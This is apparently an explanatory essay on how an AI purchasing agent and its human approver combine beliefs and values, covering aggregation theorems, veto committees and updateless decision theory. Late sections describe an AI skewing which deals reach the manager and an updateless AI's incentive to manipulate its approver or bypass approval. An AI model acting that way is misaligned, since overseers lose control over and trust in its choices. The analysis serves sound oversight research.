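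In the earlier example, contract X is worth 10 to the AI and 4 to the manager, and contract Y is worth 6 and 8. If the AI's weight is w and the manager's is 1 − w, X scores 4 + 6w and Y scores 8 − 2w, so the pair prefers X whenever w is above one half. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine what w should be or how to compare the two scales. If the AI's makers had recorded its values in units half the size, X would be worth 20 to it and Y 12, and equal weights would favour X by 12 to 10 instead of producing a tie.

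### Members who differ about both

Now suppose the AI proposes a storage yard that the manufacturer would share with the steel supplier. If steel prices rise next year (event E), the yard will expand, which is worth 0.9 to the AI and −1.1 to the manager. If they don't, it will stay small, which is worth −1.1 to the AI and 0.9 to her. Having no yard is worth 0 to both. The AI gives E a probability of 0.8, and the manager gives it 0.2. The yard's expected utility is then

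AI: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × (−1.1) = 0.5

Manager: 0.2 × (−1.1) + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.5

Both members approve, so the company builds the yard. But their utilities add up to −0.2 whether or not prices rise, so anyone who gives the members equal weight can tell in advance that the total will be lower than without the yard.

Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish (1989), in *On the Shared Preferences of Two Bayesian Decision Makers*, proved that this is a general problem. Their theorem applies under these conditions:

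- Each member has one probability function and one utility function, and ranks options by expected utility.
- The options are "horse lotteries", which assign to each state of the world a lottery over prizes with known odds.
- How much a member values a prize doesn't depend on the state in which it arrives.
- The members' probabilities differ, and so do their utilities, by more than a choice of scale.
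- Their values aren't exact opposites, so they rank at least some prizes or lotteries the same way.
- The compromise satisfies a weak Pareto condition. If both members strictly prefer one option to another, so does the compromise.

The only two sets of preferences that then satisfy both the Pareto condition and expected utility theory are the first member's own and the second member's own.

The geometric argument still works when beliefs differ, so a pair that respects the Pareto condition has to rank options by a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities. The problem is splitting that sum into one probability function and one utility function. With equal weights, an expanded yard contributes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × (−1.1) = 0.5 to the sum if prices rise, and a small yard contributes 0.8 × (−1.1) + 0.2 × 0.9 = −0.7. If prices don't rise, the figures swap. So the pair prefers an expanded yard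 if prices rise and a small one if they don't, even though the AI always prefers the expanded yard and the manager always prefers the small one. No single utility function produces both rankings. Changing the weights changes the figures, but how the pair values the three outcomes relative to each other still depends on prices unless one member has no weight.

Members who differ only in their values can compromise by using Harsanyi's sum, and members who differ only in their probabilities can average them. The human and the robot with one reward avoided this problem because they had the same values. A purchasing pair that differs in both can have coherent preferences only by taking them from one member. The preferences are the agent's if the manager signs everything, and the manager's if she throws away each draft and writes her own contract.

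An obvious repair is to let the value of an outcome depend on the state, so that an expanded yard can be good when prices rise and bad when they don't. *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* (1991), by the same three authors, shows that merely allowing this permits a continuum of compromises. But it also makes it nearly impossible to tell from anyone's preferences what their probabilities are. A contribution of 0.5 to expected utility could reflect an even chance of something worth 1 or a 10% chance of something worth 5. With a method that keeps the probabilities identifiable, the impossibility returns in all but very special cases. A composite that follows EDT or FDT needs identifiable probabilities because it has to judge how likely a predictor is to be right.

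### Agreement for opposite reasons

The yard may seem to count against the Pareto condition, since the AI and the manager agree to build it only because they disagree about everything else. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this spurious unanimity. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997), he imagines a poor, traditional country whose people all want a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some of them dislike their traditional way of life and expect the bridge to end it by bringing in foreign goods and techniques. The others love that way of life and expect the bridge to bring a little convenience and no upheaval. Mongin thinks an international organisation shouldn't treat their agreement as a reason to pay for the bridge.

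He argues that a bare preference has no authority over anyone else, though the reasons behind it may. In expected utility theory, those reasons are probabilities and utilities. When the members' reasons conflict, an outside observer has no basis for siding with the conclusion they happen to share. She has no basis for opposing it either, so the argument doesn't show that the bridge is a mistake.

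Suppose two people rank two consequences in opposite ways and their probabilities differ at all. Mongin shows that, in Leonard Savage's standard axiomatic version of expected utility theory, they will rank infinitely many pairs of acts alike for opposite reasons. *Philippe Mongin*, an obituary, mentions the example of two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident of winning.

In the yard case, no single estimate of E would lead both members to approve. The AI gains only if E is more than 55% likely, and the manager only if it is less than 45% likely. If the manager knows the AI's goals, she can infer from the proposal that the AI puts E above 55%. If she thinks it has read market reports that she hasn't, she should raise her own estimate, and refuse if it passes 45%.

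Mongin cites a 1976 proof by Robert Aumann that if two people start from the same probabilities, and their current probabilities are common knowledge, then their current probabilities must be equal. The AI and the manager can therefore stay at 0.8 and 0.2 only if they started from different probabilities or their current ones aren't common knowledge. Different starting probabilities may matter less over time. Alongside the impossibility result, *Two perspectives on consensus for (Bayesian) inference and decisions* presents general conditions under which growing evidence leads people towards the truth and so towards each other. If the beliefs merged completely, Harsanyi's theorem would apply again. But the company has to decide about the yard this year, and evidence about steel prices won't bring the members' values together.

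Agreement about probabilities alone can mislead too, as Mongin shows with an urn that holds many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. Someone then asks each of them whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. A person who drew white will answer "odd", because the other probably drew black. If both answer "odd", the questioner can work out that both drew white, so the number is two, which is even. The AI and the manager are in a similar position when each has seen one warning sign that the other hasn't. The company will learn about both signs if it asks them for their evidence, but not if it only counts approvals.

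### Giving up completeness or the Pareto condition

Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish took their theorem as a reason to weaken the demands on a group's preferences, and later developed a theory in which preferences may leave some options unranked. On this approach, the pair has a set of probability and utility functions instead of one of each. It prefers one option to another only if the first has higher expected utility under every combination in the set.

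Whether the pair prefers to build the yard depends on which combinations of probabilities and utilities the set contains. If it contains only the AI's probabilities with the AI's utilities and the manager's with hers, the yard is worth 0.5 under both, and the pair prefers to build. But someone who treats beliefs and values as separate questions might also combine the AI's probabilities with the manager's utilities. The yard is then worth 0.8 × (−1.1) + 0.2 × 0.9 = −0.7, and the manager's probabilities with the AI's utilities also give −0.7. With all four combinations in the set, the pair has no preference about the yard, even though both members prefer to build it. With either set, the pair often has no best option, which can also happen when members hold vetoes. Applying CDT, EDT or FDT to such a pair would therefore require an extra rule.

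According to Mongin, most writers on the impossibility result prefer to keep expected utility and drop the Pareto condition. The pair might average the two probabilities to get 0.5 and add the two utilities. It would then have coherent preferences and would reject the yard, which would have an expected utility of −0.2.

That is a reasonable way for an outside planner to evaluate projects. It is much harder to build into an approval system, because once the AI has proposed the yard and the manager has approved it, no one else can reject it. An approval system therefore comes close to satisfying the Pareto condition, at least for proposals that reach the manager. So if the AI and the manager differ in both beliefs and values, and both affect what happens, we should expect their joint outputs to violate expected utility theory eventually.

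Mongin also considers a restricted Pareto condition, which counts a unanimous preference only if the members also rank the probabilities and the utilities behind it the same way. This avoids the impossibility without making either member a dictator. A company could imitate it by having the AI and the manager separately write on a form how likely a price rise is and which size of yard they would prefer. They would give opposite answers to both questions, so the project would go to someone else for review. Mongin doesn't think the restriction is enough, because members can still agree on the wrong probabilities, as they do with the urn.

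### Weights that shift towards the better predictor

Another approach keeps the Pareto condition but lets the members' weights change over time. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, studies two players who build a machine to act for them both, such as two countries that share a powerful AI system or a couple who buy a domestic robot. Applying his result to an AI and its approver is a further step, because they would be parts of the machine as well as its owners.

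In his example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. Neither cares about the colour. An equal split gives each 20. But if the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer this arrangement, which is in effect a bet on the colour, to an equal split.

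No robot that maximizes a fixed weighted sum after seeing the cake can carry out this policy. If Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, the robot splits the cake. If her weight is higher, she gets the whole cake whatever its colour, and if it is lower, Bob does. At exactly one third or two thirds, the robot is indifferent between splitting the cake and giving it all to one player, so the other player still expects at most 20.

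Critch proves that a policy is Pareto optimal if and only if, for some starting weights w₁ and w₂, its choice at every step maximizes

w₁ P₁(o | do(a)) E₁(U₁ | h, next act) + w₂ P₂(o | do(a)) E₂(U₂ | h, next act).

Here o stands for everything the machine has observed so far, a for its past acts, and h for the two together. P₁(o | do(a)) is the probability player 1 assigned in advance to those observations, given those acts. E₁ is the expectation under player 1's beliefs, assuming the machine will keep to its policy later. The machine therefore uses each player's own beliefs to judge what is good for that player, and each player's weight grows or shrinks according to how well those beliefs predicted the machine's observations. If the two players have the same beliefs, the probabilities are equal and drop out, which leaves Harsanyi's sum.

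The purchasing pair can also use the recursion to choose between contracts X and Y. Let E now be an event that affects neither contract, such as frost in the first week of December, to which the AI again gives probability 0.8 and the manager 0.2. They start with equal weights and put off the choice until the week is over. If there is frost, the AI's weight becomes 0.8 and the manager's 0.2, so X scores 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8 and Y scores 6.4. If there isn't, the weights are reversed, so X scores 5.2 and Y scores 7.6. The pair signs X after a frost and Y otherwise. Beforehand, the AI expects 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2 from this plan, and the manager expects 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 8 = 7.2. A fair coin toss between the contracts would give them only 8 and 6.

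Critics of spurious unanimity will object that the bet has the same flaw as the yard. Both members approve of the bet only because they disagree about the weather, and at most one of them can be well informed. But the bet on X and Y only divides value, since the total is 14 either way, while building the yard destroys some. Critch's condition doesn't distinguish between the two cases. With equal starting weights, it implies that the yard should be built, because the expected utilities sum to 1 and the alternative is worth 0.

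The later version by Desai and colleagues makes the shifting weights look more like the beliefs of a single agent. They add a hidden variable B, which equals 1 or 2 and never changes. If B is 1, the world works as player 1 believes and player 1's utility is the one to maximize. If B is 2, both belong to player 2. The machine starts by giving B = 1 the probability w₁, and after the history h it gives each value j a probability proportional to

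w_j P_j(o | a).

This is ordinary Bayesian updating, and the machine's best policy in this invented world is Pareto optimal for the two players. So a pair can have one probability function and one utility function. This doesn't contradict the 1989 theorem, because the value of an outcome now depends on the state, namely on B. B is a strange thing to have beliefs about, since no observation could show that the manager's values had been correct all along. Critch calls it "merely a fiction" and notes that many would consider it an error to mix questions of fact and value in one variable.

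Desai and colleagues also built a small version of the machine, which moves across a grid representing a frozen lake. Player 1 wants it to reach one goal and believes that every move succeeds. Player 2 wants it to reach another goal and believes that each move fails 20% of the time. In a world where moves never failed, the machine first headed for player 2's goal, but after eight successes in a row it turned back and went to player 1's. Under player 2's beliefs, such a run had a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 17%, so it raised player 1's weight about sixfold relative to player 2's. In a world where moves could fail, the first move failed. Player 1 had considered that impossible, so player 1's weight fell to zero.

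Desai and colleagues then simulated the rest of the journey 100 times from each position to estimate what the losing player would expect at every step. Player 2's expectation stayed high until the machine turned, then dropped sharply. They worry that a player in that position might want to end the cooperation. A manager who has agreed to sign X after a frost, but has not yet signed it, could end the cooperation by refusing to sign.

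Critch's result has other limits:

- It doesn't determine the starting weights. A policy that serves only the AI is Pareto optimal too, and the members would have to bargain over anything fairer.
- It assumes that the players know each other's beliefs and, having taken them into account, still disagree. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, call this assumption critical. It fails for a manager who hasn't read the supplier's messages, because she would have good reason to learn from the AI before she bets against it.
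- A player may gain by misreporting beliefs or values.
- It assumes a clear line between the machine and its surroundings, so it doesn't cover a machine that others can copy or simulate. Critch lists Newcomb-like problems among the open questions.

The last limit matters most for a composite that is supposed to follow FDT. The players choose the policy before any observation and then stick to it, as a follower of UDT would. But nobody has yet proved a similar result for the cases FDT was designed for.

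### Pooling two members into one

Some researchers combine the members directly. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, represent each agent i as a probability distribution Pᵢ over outcomes, which describes both what the agent expects and what it favours. The agent's utility from outcome o is log Pᵢ(o). They justify this choice by the fact that training rewards language models for assigning high log-probability to the text they see. The paper is mainly about the parts of one neural network, so applying its model to an AI and its manager is again an extension.

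There are two standard ways to pool distributions. A linear pool takes their weighted average. A logarithmic pool multiplies them, with each raised to the power of its weight, and rescales the result so that it adds up to 1:

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ / Z.

The weights β₁ and β₂ add up to 1, and Z is the rescaling constant. A member gains from the pool if its expected utility is higher under P than under its own distribution. Suppose there are three possible suppliers. The AI assigns them probabilities of 90%, 7% and 3%, and the manager assigns them 90%, 3% and 7%. The logarithmic pool with equal weights gives about 90.8%, 4.6% and 4.6%. Each member's expected utility rises from −0.386 to −0.381, because the pool gives the supplier they both favour a slightly higher probability than either member does. The linear pool gives 90%, 5% and 5%, and each member's expected utility falls from −0.386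 to −0.403.

Lee and colleagues prove that the linear pool can never make one member better off without making another worse off. They compare it to picking one member at random as dictator. The logarithmic pool can benefit every member, but only if there are at least three outcomes. With two outcomes, the pool always lies between the members' figures, so at least one member is worse off. For example, if the AI gives "sign" 80% and the manager gives it 20%, an equal pool gives it 50% and both are worse off. A manager who can only sign or refuse is in this situation, which is a small reason to let the AI present several drafts. Even with many outcomes, there are some sets of members for which no weights make the pool benefit everyone.

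This doesn't overturn the theorem of Seidenfeld and colleagues, because a single distribution can't represent a member whose beliefs and values differ. The AI may think a strike likely and also want to avoid it, and neither pool can represent both. One can also infer little from the pool about how many members there are, because Lee and colleagues show that any distribution that gives every outcome some probability can be split into as many different members as one likes. Someone who had only the pair's overall distribution could describe it as the pool of two agents or of twenty.

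### Whether couples spend like one consumer

For most of the twentieth century, economists treated a household's joint choices as those of one consumer with one utility function. This assumption can be tested. It implies that, if the household is compensated for the lost purchasing power, a one-dollar rise in the price of wine changes its demand for clothes by the same amount as a one-dollar rise in the price of clothes changes its demand for wine. This is called the symmetry condition. The assumption also implies income pooling, which means that the household's spending doesn't depend on which member earned the money.

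Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, tested both conditions on a series of Canadian surveys of household spending. The symmetry condition held for people living alone but failed for couples, and income pooling failed for couples too. If symmetry had also failed for people living alone, the problem could have been the data or the theory of consumer choice.

They also tested a weaker theory, which they call the collective setting. It assumes only that couples choose efficiently, meaning no other way of spending their money would make one partner better off without hurting the other. Such a couple maximizes a weighted sum of two utility functions, but the weights may depend on prices and on who earns what. Because a couple has only one ratio of weights, prices can disturb the symmetry condition in only one limited way. The couples' spending passed every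 test of this theory.

Browning, Bourguignon and colleagues (1994) studied Canadian couples without children in *Income and Outcomes*. Assuming efficiency, they found that spending on each partner depended on the partners' relative incomes and ages and on their lifetime wealth, so the weights may depend on these too. Bobonis (2009) and Attanasio and Lechene (2014) studied a Mexican programme that paid cash to mothers in randomly chosen villages. Both found that households didn't spend like one consumer, but that their spending was consistent with efficiency. Wasteful households could also pass a test that has little power to detect waste, so this support for efficiency is weaker than the evidence against the single consumer.

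Two people with different values can apparently manage their affairs without obvious waste, which is encouraging for an AI and its manager, but couples can do this without having one set of preferences. These tests also provide little evidence about members who also disagree about the future, because couples mostly divide a known budget among known goods. Couples have years to talk things over, whereas a manager may spend ten minutes on a draft.

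The same methods could work on a purchasing record. *Efficient Intra-household Allocations and Distribution Factors* (Bourguignon, Browning and Chiappori, 2006) shows how to test the collective theory when prices don't vary. The test uses distribution factors, which affect the members' relative weights but not their tastes or their budget. These might be the manager's workload that week and the share of the AI's recent drafts that she accepted. If either factor changes what the company buys while its needs and budget stay the same, the pair doesn't have one fixed set of preferences. If both do, an auditor can compare the two factors' effects on each category of purchase. In an efficient pair, both factors affect purchases only through the ratio of the members' weights, so if workload has twice the effect of past acceptances on steel purchases, it must also have twice the effect on freight.

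## Approving single acts and approving a whole policy

An approver who can refuse any draft has a veto. In practice the AI has one too, because the approver never sees a contract the AI doesn't propose. The pair therefore changes course only when both members agree. This makes the pair's choices depend on what it already has, and it can leave both members worse off than if they had agreed on a policy in advance.

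### A committee of two vetoes

Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) describes a committee that shares a pizza and swaps it for another only if no member objects. One member cares only about having pepperoni, and the other only about having mushrooms. The committee will trade a plain cheese pizza for one with either topping, and a pizza with one topping for one with both. But it won't trade a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or the reverse, because one member would object.

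Contract X is worth 10 to the purchasing AI and 4 to the manager, while contract Y is worth 6 to the AI and 8 to the manager. If X is in force, the AI never proposes switching to Y. If Y is in force, the manager refuses to switch to X. The contract the company signs next year therefore depends on which one it signed this year, a pattern Wentworth calls path dependence.

If the pair were indifferent, it would swap X for Y and back again whenever the swap was free, and it would choose whichever option came with even the smallest bonus. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) uses this "small improvement test" to tell indifference from a missing preference. Suppose the supplier improves X by 0.5 for each member, making it worth 10.5 and 4.5. The manager still won't give up Y for it. The pair's preferences are therefore incomplete, because it neither ranks X and Y nor treats them as equally good.

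Nobody can exploit this gap to charge the pair for a series of changes that ends where it began. Suppose a broker charges a fee for each change of contract and tries to move the company from X through several other contracts and back to X. Each change needs both members' consent, so neither member's utility can fall at any step. But returning to X after paying the fees would leave both worse off, so at least one of them must refuse a change along the way. This argument assumes that each member cares about the fees and has stable, consistent values. A company that replaced its manager partway through could still go through every change and pay all the fees.

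Wentworth also argues that, conversely, if an agent chooses among finitely many options and has no circular preferences, some committee with vetoes would have exactly the same preferences. The pizza example needs a committee of two. Wentworth's main real-world example is a financial market, whose holdings depend on how past trades divided wealth among the traders, even when prices end up the same.

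Missing preferences are easy to overlook in data. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that the comparisons developers use to align AI systems generally force people to choose between two options rather than leave them unranked. This can make a fully rational person look less than rational. A developer who trained a new purchasing AI on the records of the agent and its approver would have the same problem. The company kept X one year when it could have switched to Y, and kept Y another year when it could have switched to X. These choices look contradictory unless the records also show which contract was in force.

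### Whether the members would sign away their vetoes

Four years later Wentworth changed his mind about committees. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that members with vetoes would do better to agree in advance to give some of them up, and that the committee would then end up with complete preferences. In their example, John and David share a pizza and value the toppings differently:

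| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose they start with mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time, and the only swaps on offer are the two they veto. John then averages 1.5 and David 2. If both give up their vetoes, mushroom becomes anchovy and anchovy becomes pepperoni, so John averages 2 and David 2.5.

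The bargain can fail if one swap comes up more often than the other. If the two men start with anchovy three quarters of the time, giving up both vetoes lowers David's average from 2.5 to 2.25. Wentworth and Lorell fix this with a lottery at the signing of the contract, in which David gives up his veto with probability one third. Anchovy then turns up as often as before, but all the mushroom pizzas have in effect become pepperoni, and each man's average rises by 0.25.

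Wentworth and Lorell claim that a similar contract exists whenever a committee prefers one option to another and can't rank some third option against either. Without such a trio, the committee's choices already fit a utility function. So a committee that has made every worthwhile bargain behaves like a single utility maximiser. If this applied to the AI and its manager, ordinary bargaining would gradually make them act as a single decision-maker.

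They present the argument as an intuitive sketch and list several gaps in it. John and David must have the same beliefs about which swaps are coming, or there may be no lottery that both find attractive. If new information can change how much a topping is worth to them, John and David may have to commit to a policy instead of a fixed ranking. The first gap is serious for a purchasing pair, because when members differ in both beliefs and values, no compromise between them satisfies both expected utility theory and the Pareto condition.

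The argument also threatened the philosopher Elliott Thornley's proposal to use incomplete preferences to build AI systems that don't resist being switched off. Thornley replied that Wentworth and Lorell had considered only agents that judge each trade in isolation. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) supports this reply with theorems about an agent that looks ahead at whole plans, discards any plan strictly worse than another, and picks freely among the rest. Such an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when it is uncertain about the future.

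Suppose this agent has a mushroom pizza and knows that it can trade it for anchovy and then trade the anchovy for pepperoni. It rules out keeping the mushroom pizza because pepperoni is better. It may then stop at anchovy or go on to pepperoni, and it still has no preference between them. One could object that once it has picked, it acts just like an agent that had a preference all along. Petersen compares it to a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking, an observer can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have walked the other way.

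Petersen's theorems are about one agent, but a pair could use the same rule if its members voted on plans. The pair would still have no utility function, so the theorems undercut the claim that bargaining must produce one. The theorems don't support voting on each trade separately. John and David vote that way and stay with mushroom, even though they could both have had something they like better.

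### Two deals and a coin

A case with a single coin toss shows most clearly what the AI and the manager lose by voting on each deal separately. If the coin lands heads, the steel supplier offers a deal worth 3 to the AI and −1 to the manager. If it lands tails, the two values are swapped. Without a deal, both get 0.

If the pair approves each deal as it arrives, the manager refuses on heads and the AI proposes nothing on tails. Both get 0. If they instead approve the policy "always accept" before the toss, each expects

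0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1.

Both members prefer the policy, but a pair that votes on single deals never follows it. So an approval system can violate the Pareto condition for policies, even though it comes close to satisfying it for the proposals that reach the manager.

Once the coin has landed on heads, the manager loses 1 by keeping to the policy. If the supplier is likely to return, she may still have an ordinary causal reason to keep to it. Let d be the probability of another toss after each one, and suppose that a single refusal would end the arrangement for good. Accepting costs her 1 now and preserves an expected future gain of d / (1 − d), so she expects to gain by accepting whenever d is above one half. The risk also shrinks over time. Over ten tosses she expects to gain 10, and she makes an overall loss only if there are fewer than three tails, which happens about 5% of the time.

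Changing the default has the same effect as approving the policy. If every deal goes ahead unless both members cancel it, the AI keeps the deal on heads, the manager keeps the deal on tails, and each expects 1. But this rule would also let through a deal worth 1 to the AI and −3 to the manager.

Philosophers disagree about whether someone with incomplete preferences should judge a gamble as a whole or state by state. Suppose one plan signs X on heads and Y on tails, and another signs Y on heads and X on tails. The supplier improves both contracts by 0.5 for both the AI and the manager, but only under the first plan. If the pair compares the plans state by state, it can't rank them, because it can't rank the improved X against Y or the improved Y against X. If it compares them as a whole, the first plan offers the same chances of the same contracts, each slightly better. Francis and Gustafsson,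 in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that a rational agent must prefer such a plan. The AI and the manager would both prefer it, since each expects 0.5 more from it.

This principle doesn't settle the case of the two deals, because the pair doesn't rank either deal above having no deal. The argument for "always accept" in this case depends on adding up each member's gains and losses across heads and tails.

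### A promise that the human must keep

In Parfit's case of the stranded traveller, the person who makes the promise is also the one who has to keep it. Now give the traveller a phone with an AI agent that negotiates for him but can't spend money without his approval. The AI promises the driver $1,000 on arrival in the city. The rescue is worth $1,000,000 to the traveller, and the driver is 99% accurate about whether the pair will pay. If it will, the pair expects

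0.99 × ($1,000,000 − $1,000) = $989,010.

If the traveller will refuse to pay once he is safe, the pair's expected payoff is only 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. The AI's sincerity doesn't matter to the driver unless the traveller will approve the payment. If the AI doesn't know what sort of person the traveller is, each percentage point it adds to the probability that he will pay raises the expected value of the promise by about $9,790.

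Petersen distinguishes three ways of choosing over time, and the pair could use any of them. A naive chooser adopts the plan that looks best now and reconsiders at every step. A naive pair would promise in good faith and then refuse to pay, and the driver would foresee this. A sophisticated chooser works backwards and adopts the best plan that it will actually carry out. If the AI reasons this way and foresees that the traveller won't pay, it makes no promise and he stays in the desert. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and keeps to it even when a later step looks bad. Petersen notes that AI researchers often call this last approach "updatelessness".

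The pair gets its $989,010 only if both members are resolute, because in the city the AI must still propose the payment and the traveller must still approve it.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that in the desert even followers of CDT and EDT would gladly bind themselves to pay the driver. They argue that if it is rational to bind yourself, it is also rational to act as though you had. They make the same argument about a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, which they consider equivalent to the desert case. Many people would pay the driver but take both boxes, and Yudkowsky and Soares suggest this may be because refusing to pay betrays someone who saved the traveller's life. A traveller who approves the payment out of gratitude gets the same result as one who follows FDT, as long as the driver can tell that he is grateful.

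The traveller can avoid the problem by approving earlier. In the desert, the AI asks him to authorise a payment that the phone will make on arrival, then shows the driver the authorisation. His approval now causes the rescue, so he approves no matter which decision theory he follows. The payment standard AP2 already allows something similar for users who are absent at the time of purchase.

### When the approval comes

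Counterfactual mugging is harder because the person who pays gets nothing in return. As before, the predictor asks for $100 if the coin lands heads. If it lands tails, the predictor pays $10,000 to anyone who would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying therefore has an expected value of $4,950.

Suppose the AI is updateless and its human approver judges each proposal after seeing the coin. The coin lands on heads and the AI proposes to pay. The approver sees that the $10,000 can no longer be won and refuses. In the earlier notation, A(heads) is "pay", but C(heads) = H(heads, "pay") is "refuse". The predictor forecasts C, so the composite would have received nothing on tails either. Its policy is worth $0, and it isn't updateless even though the AI is.

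| AI | Human approval | After heads | Value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updateless | After heads, decided afresh | No payment | $0 |
| Decides afresh | After heads, updateless | No payment | $0 |
| Updateless | After heads, updateless | Payment | $4,950 |
| Carries out the approved policy | Once, before the forecast | Payment | $4,950 |

In the second row, the AI never proposes the payment, so the approver's willingness to make it has no effect. Both members of the pair have to be updateless if they vote on each act, but neither has to be if the human approves a binding policy once and the AI carries it out.

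The approval must also come before the forecast, at least if the approver follows CDT. Suppose the predictor made the forecast last week and will toss the coin tomorrow. An approver who follows CDT refuses, because her answer today can't change the forecast and a policy of paying costs her $50 on average. An approver who follows EDT accepts, because her approval would be good evidence that the predictor expected payment. A company that wants to avoid disputes about decision theory should therefore collect its approvals before anyone starts to predict what it will do.

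A policy can still take new information into account. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses a version of counterfactual mugging with stakes of $10 and $100 to work out when an updateless agent should act on what it learns. The coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and the agent sees some practice tosses first.

If the predictor asks what the agent would do after seeing those particular tosses, the agent should use them and pay only if the probability of heads is below 10/11. After ten heads in ten practice tosses, the probability of another is 11/12, so it should refuse. If the predictor instead considers everything the agent might have seen, and pays out with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying, the agent should ignore the practice tosses and treat the coin as fair. An updateless agent should use information exactly when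 the predictor's reasoning takes it into account.

The same test could guide an approver. Suppose the steel supplier understands that the manufacturer will pay the $50,000 premium unless the steel fails inspection. The supplier has already allowed for a failed inspection, so the manager can refuse to pay for bad steel without making the company's promises less believable. But if she refuses because the steel has arrived and nobody can make her pay, she defeats the purpose of the promise.

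### The case for deciding afresh

Not everyone accepts that a past plan gives a person a reason to act. In an online comment, Gustafsson considers an agent that has given up option A for option B, with no preference between them, and then gets the chance to take a slightly worse version of A. The agent could protect itself with a policy of refusing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Gustafsson objects that the agent has no reason to follow the policy at that point, because B isn't better than the worse version of A and the original A is no longer available.

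The same goes for the traveller in the city, who can keep $1,000 or lose it and can no longer choose to be left in the desert. Yudkowsky and Soares report that the causal theorists Burgess and Joyce accept this consequence and hold that it can be rational to bind oneself beforehand and also rational to refuse later if one isn't bound. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a theory is a poor candidate for the correct one if following it means giving it up. That may be a fair complaint about a theory of rational choice, but an approver's job provides separate reasons to reconsider.

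Companies employ approvers partly because the AI may have made a mistake or may have different goals. The case for "always accept" depends on a fair coin. If the probability of heads is h, the policy is worth 3 − 4h to the manager, so she loses on average when h is above 75%. An AI that negotiates with the supplier can influence which deals come up. If it arranges for 80% of them to be the kind it prefers, the policy is worth 2.2 to the AI and −0.2 to her. A manager who votes on each deal can't lose this way, but with a fair coin she gives up an expected 1 per toss. That may be reasonable if she has little evidence about the AI.

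A policy also cannot list every exception. Suppose the traveller learns in the city that the driver had sabotaged his car. A policy of always paying would reward her for the sabotage, while a traveller who decides again in the city would refuse. Defenders of UDT can say that the best policy already contains this exception. But a written authorisation on a phone, like the company's approval procedure, covers only what its writer thought of at the time.

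One way to keep much of the benefit of both is for the manager to approve "always accept" for a batch of twenty tosses and count the heads. With a fair coin, the chance of fifteen or more is only 2%. If that happens, she doesn't renew the policy, but she lets the accepted deals stand, so the supplier can still rely on them. At fifteen heads she breaks even, since she loses 15 and gains 5 × 3 = 15. If an AI knew about the rule and stopped at fourteen heads, she would still be 4 better off than if she had refused every deal.

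This works because the losses are small and frequent enough to count. It doesn't help with a single large commitment, such as a contract that ties up the company's money for ten years, where a fresh review of the act itself is much more useful.

### Trust between the AI and its approver

An updateless AI has a reason to object to such a fresh look, or at least to try to get around it. Demski and colleagues' definition of trust makes this problem clear. One agent trusts another if, given the opportunity, it wouldn't prefer to modify the other. The definition covers a person's trust in an AI, an AI's trust in a person, and an agent's trust in its later self.

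By this definition, the AI in the desert doesn't trust a traveller who will refuse to pay. If it could change his mind, or arrange a payment he can't stop, the pair's expected payoff would rise by $979,010. Even an AI that wants only what is best for him would therefore have an incentive to manipulate him or bypass his approval. Demski and colleagues hope research on trust will help with this problem, because they want AI systems that are content to let people make their own decisions. The incentive disappears in this case if the traveller authorises the payment before the rescue.

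They prove that an agent following UDT1.1, the version that picks a whole policy at once, never strictly prefers to modify itself. Their main assumption is that the world responds only to what the agent does, not to how it thinks. Any plan that includes a self-modification then has an equally valuable alternative that produces the same outward behaviour without one. They find this result unsatisfying because a single calculation has settled everything and the agent never has to rely on a later decision.

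Demski and colleagues therefore prove a similar result for the older UDT1, which chooses each act separately, but this result needs stronger assumptions. One is that the agent knows its later choices will come from the same decision rule, even if it can't predict them. Another is that it can judge how good those choices will be about as well as if it already knew them. An AI might have this knowledge about its own future choices, but it has much less about those of a human approver, who may not follow any version of UDT. They call their proofs sketches and say that the research is far from giving practical advice.

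Wanting the same thing doesn't guarantee trust either. *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* treats one agent as a series of instances, each making one choice based on what it expects its successors to do. In one informal example, Dean thinks of himself as hard-working. He ought to go to bed early so he can work well tomorrow. But he doesn't believe tomorrow's Dean will work hard, so he stays up late to get something done now, and the next day he does the same.

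In the formal version, all the instances share one reward. Each makes a poor choice because it correctly expects its successors to punish any departure from the pattern. No single instance can do better by changing, so the pattern is stable. The AI and the manager can get stuck in a similar way if each expects the other to block the supplier's premium. The manager never sees a promise bring any benefit, so she has no reason to start approving promises. Replacing the AI with a new model won't help if the new model learns from the old one's records.

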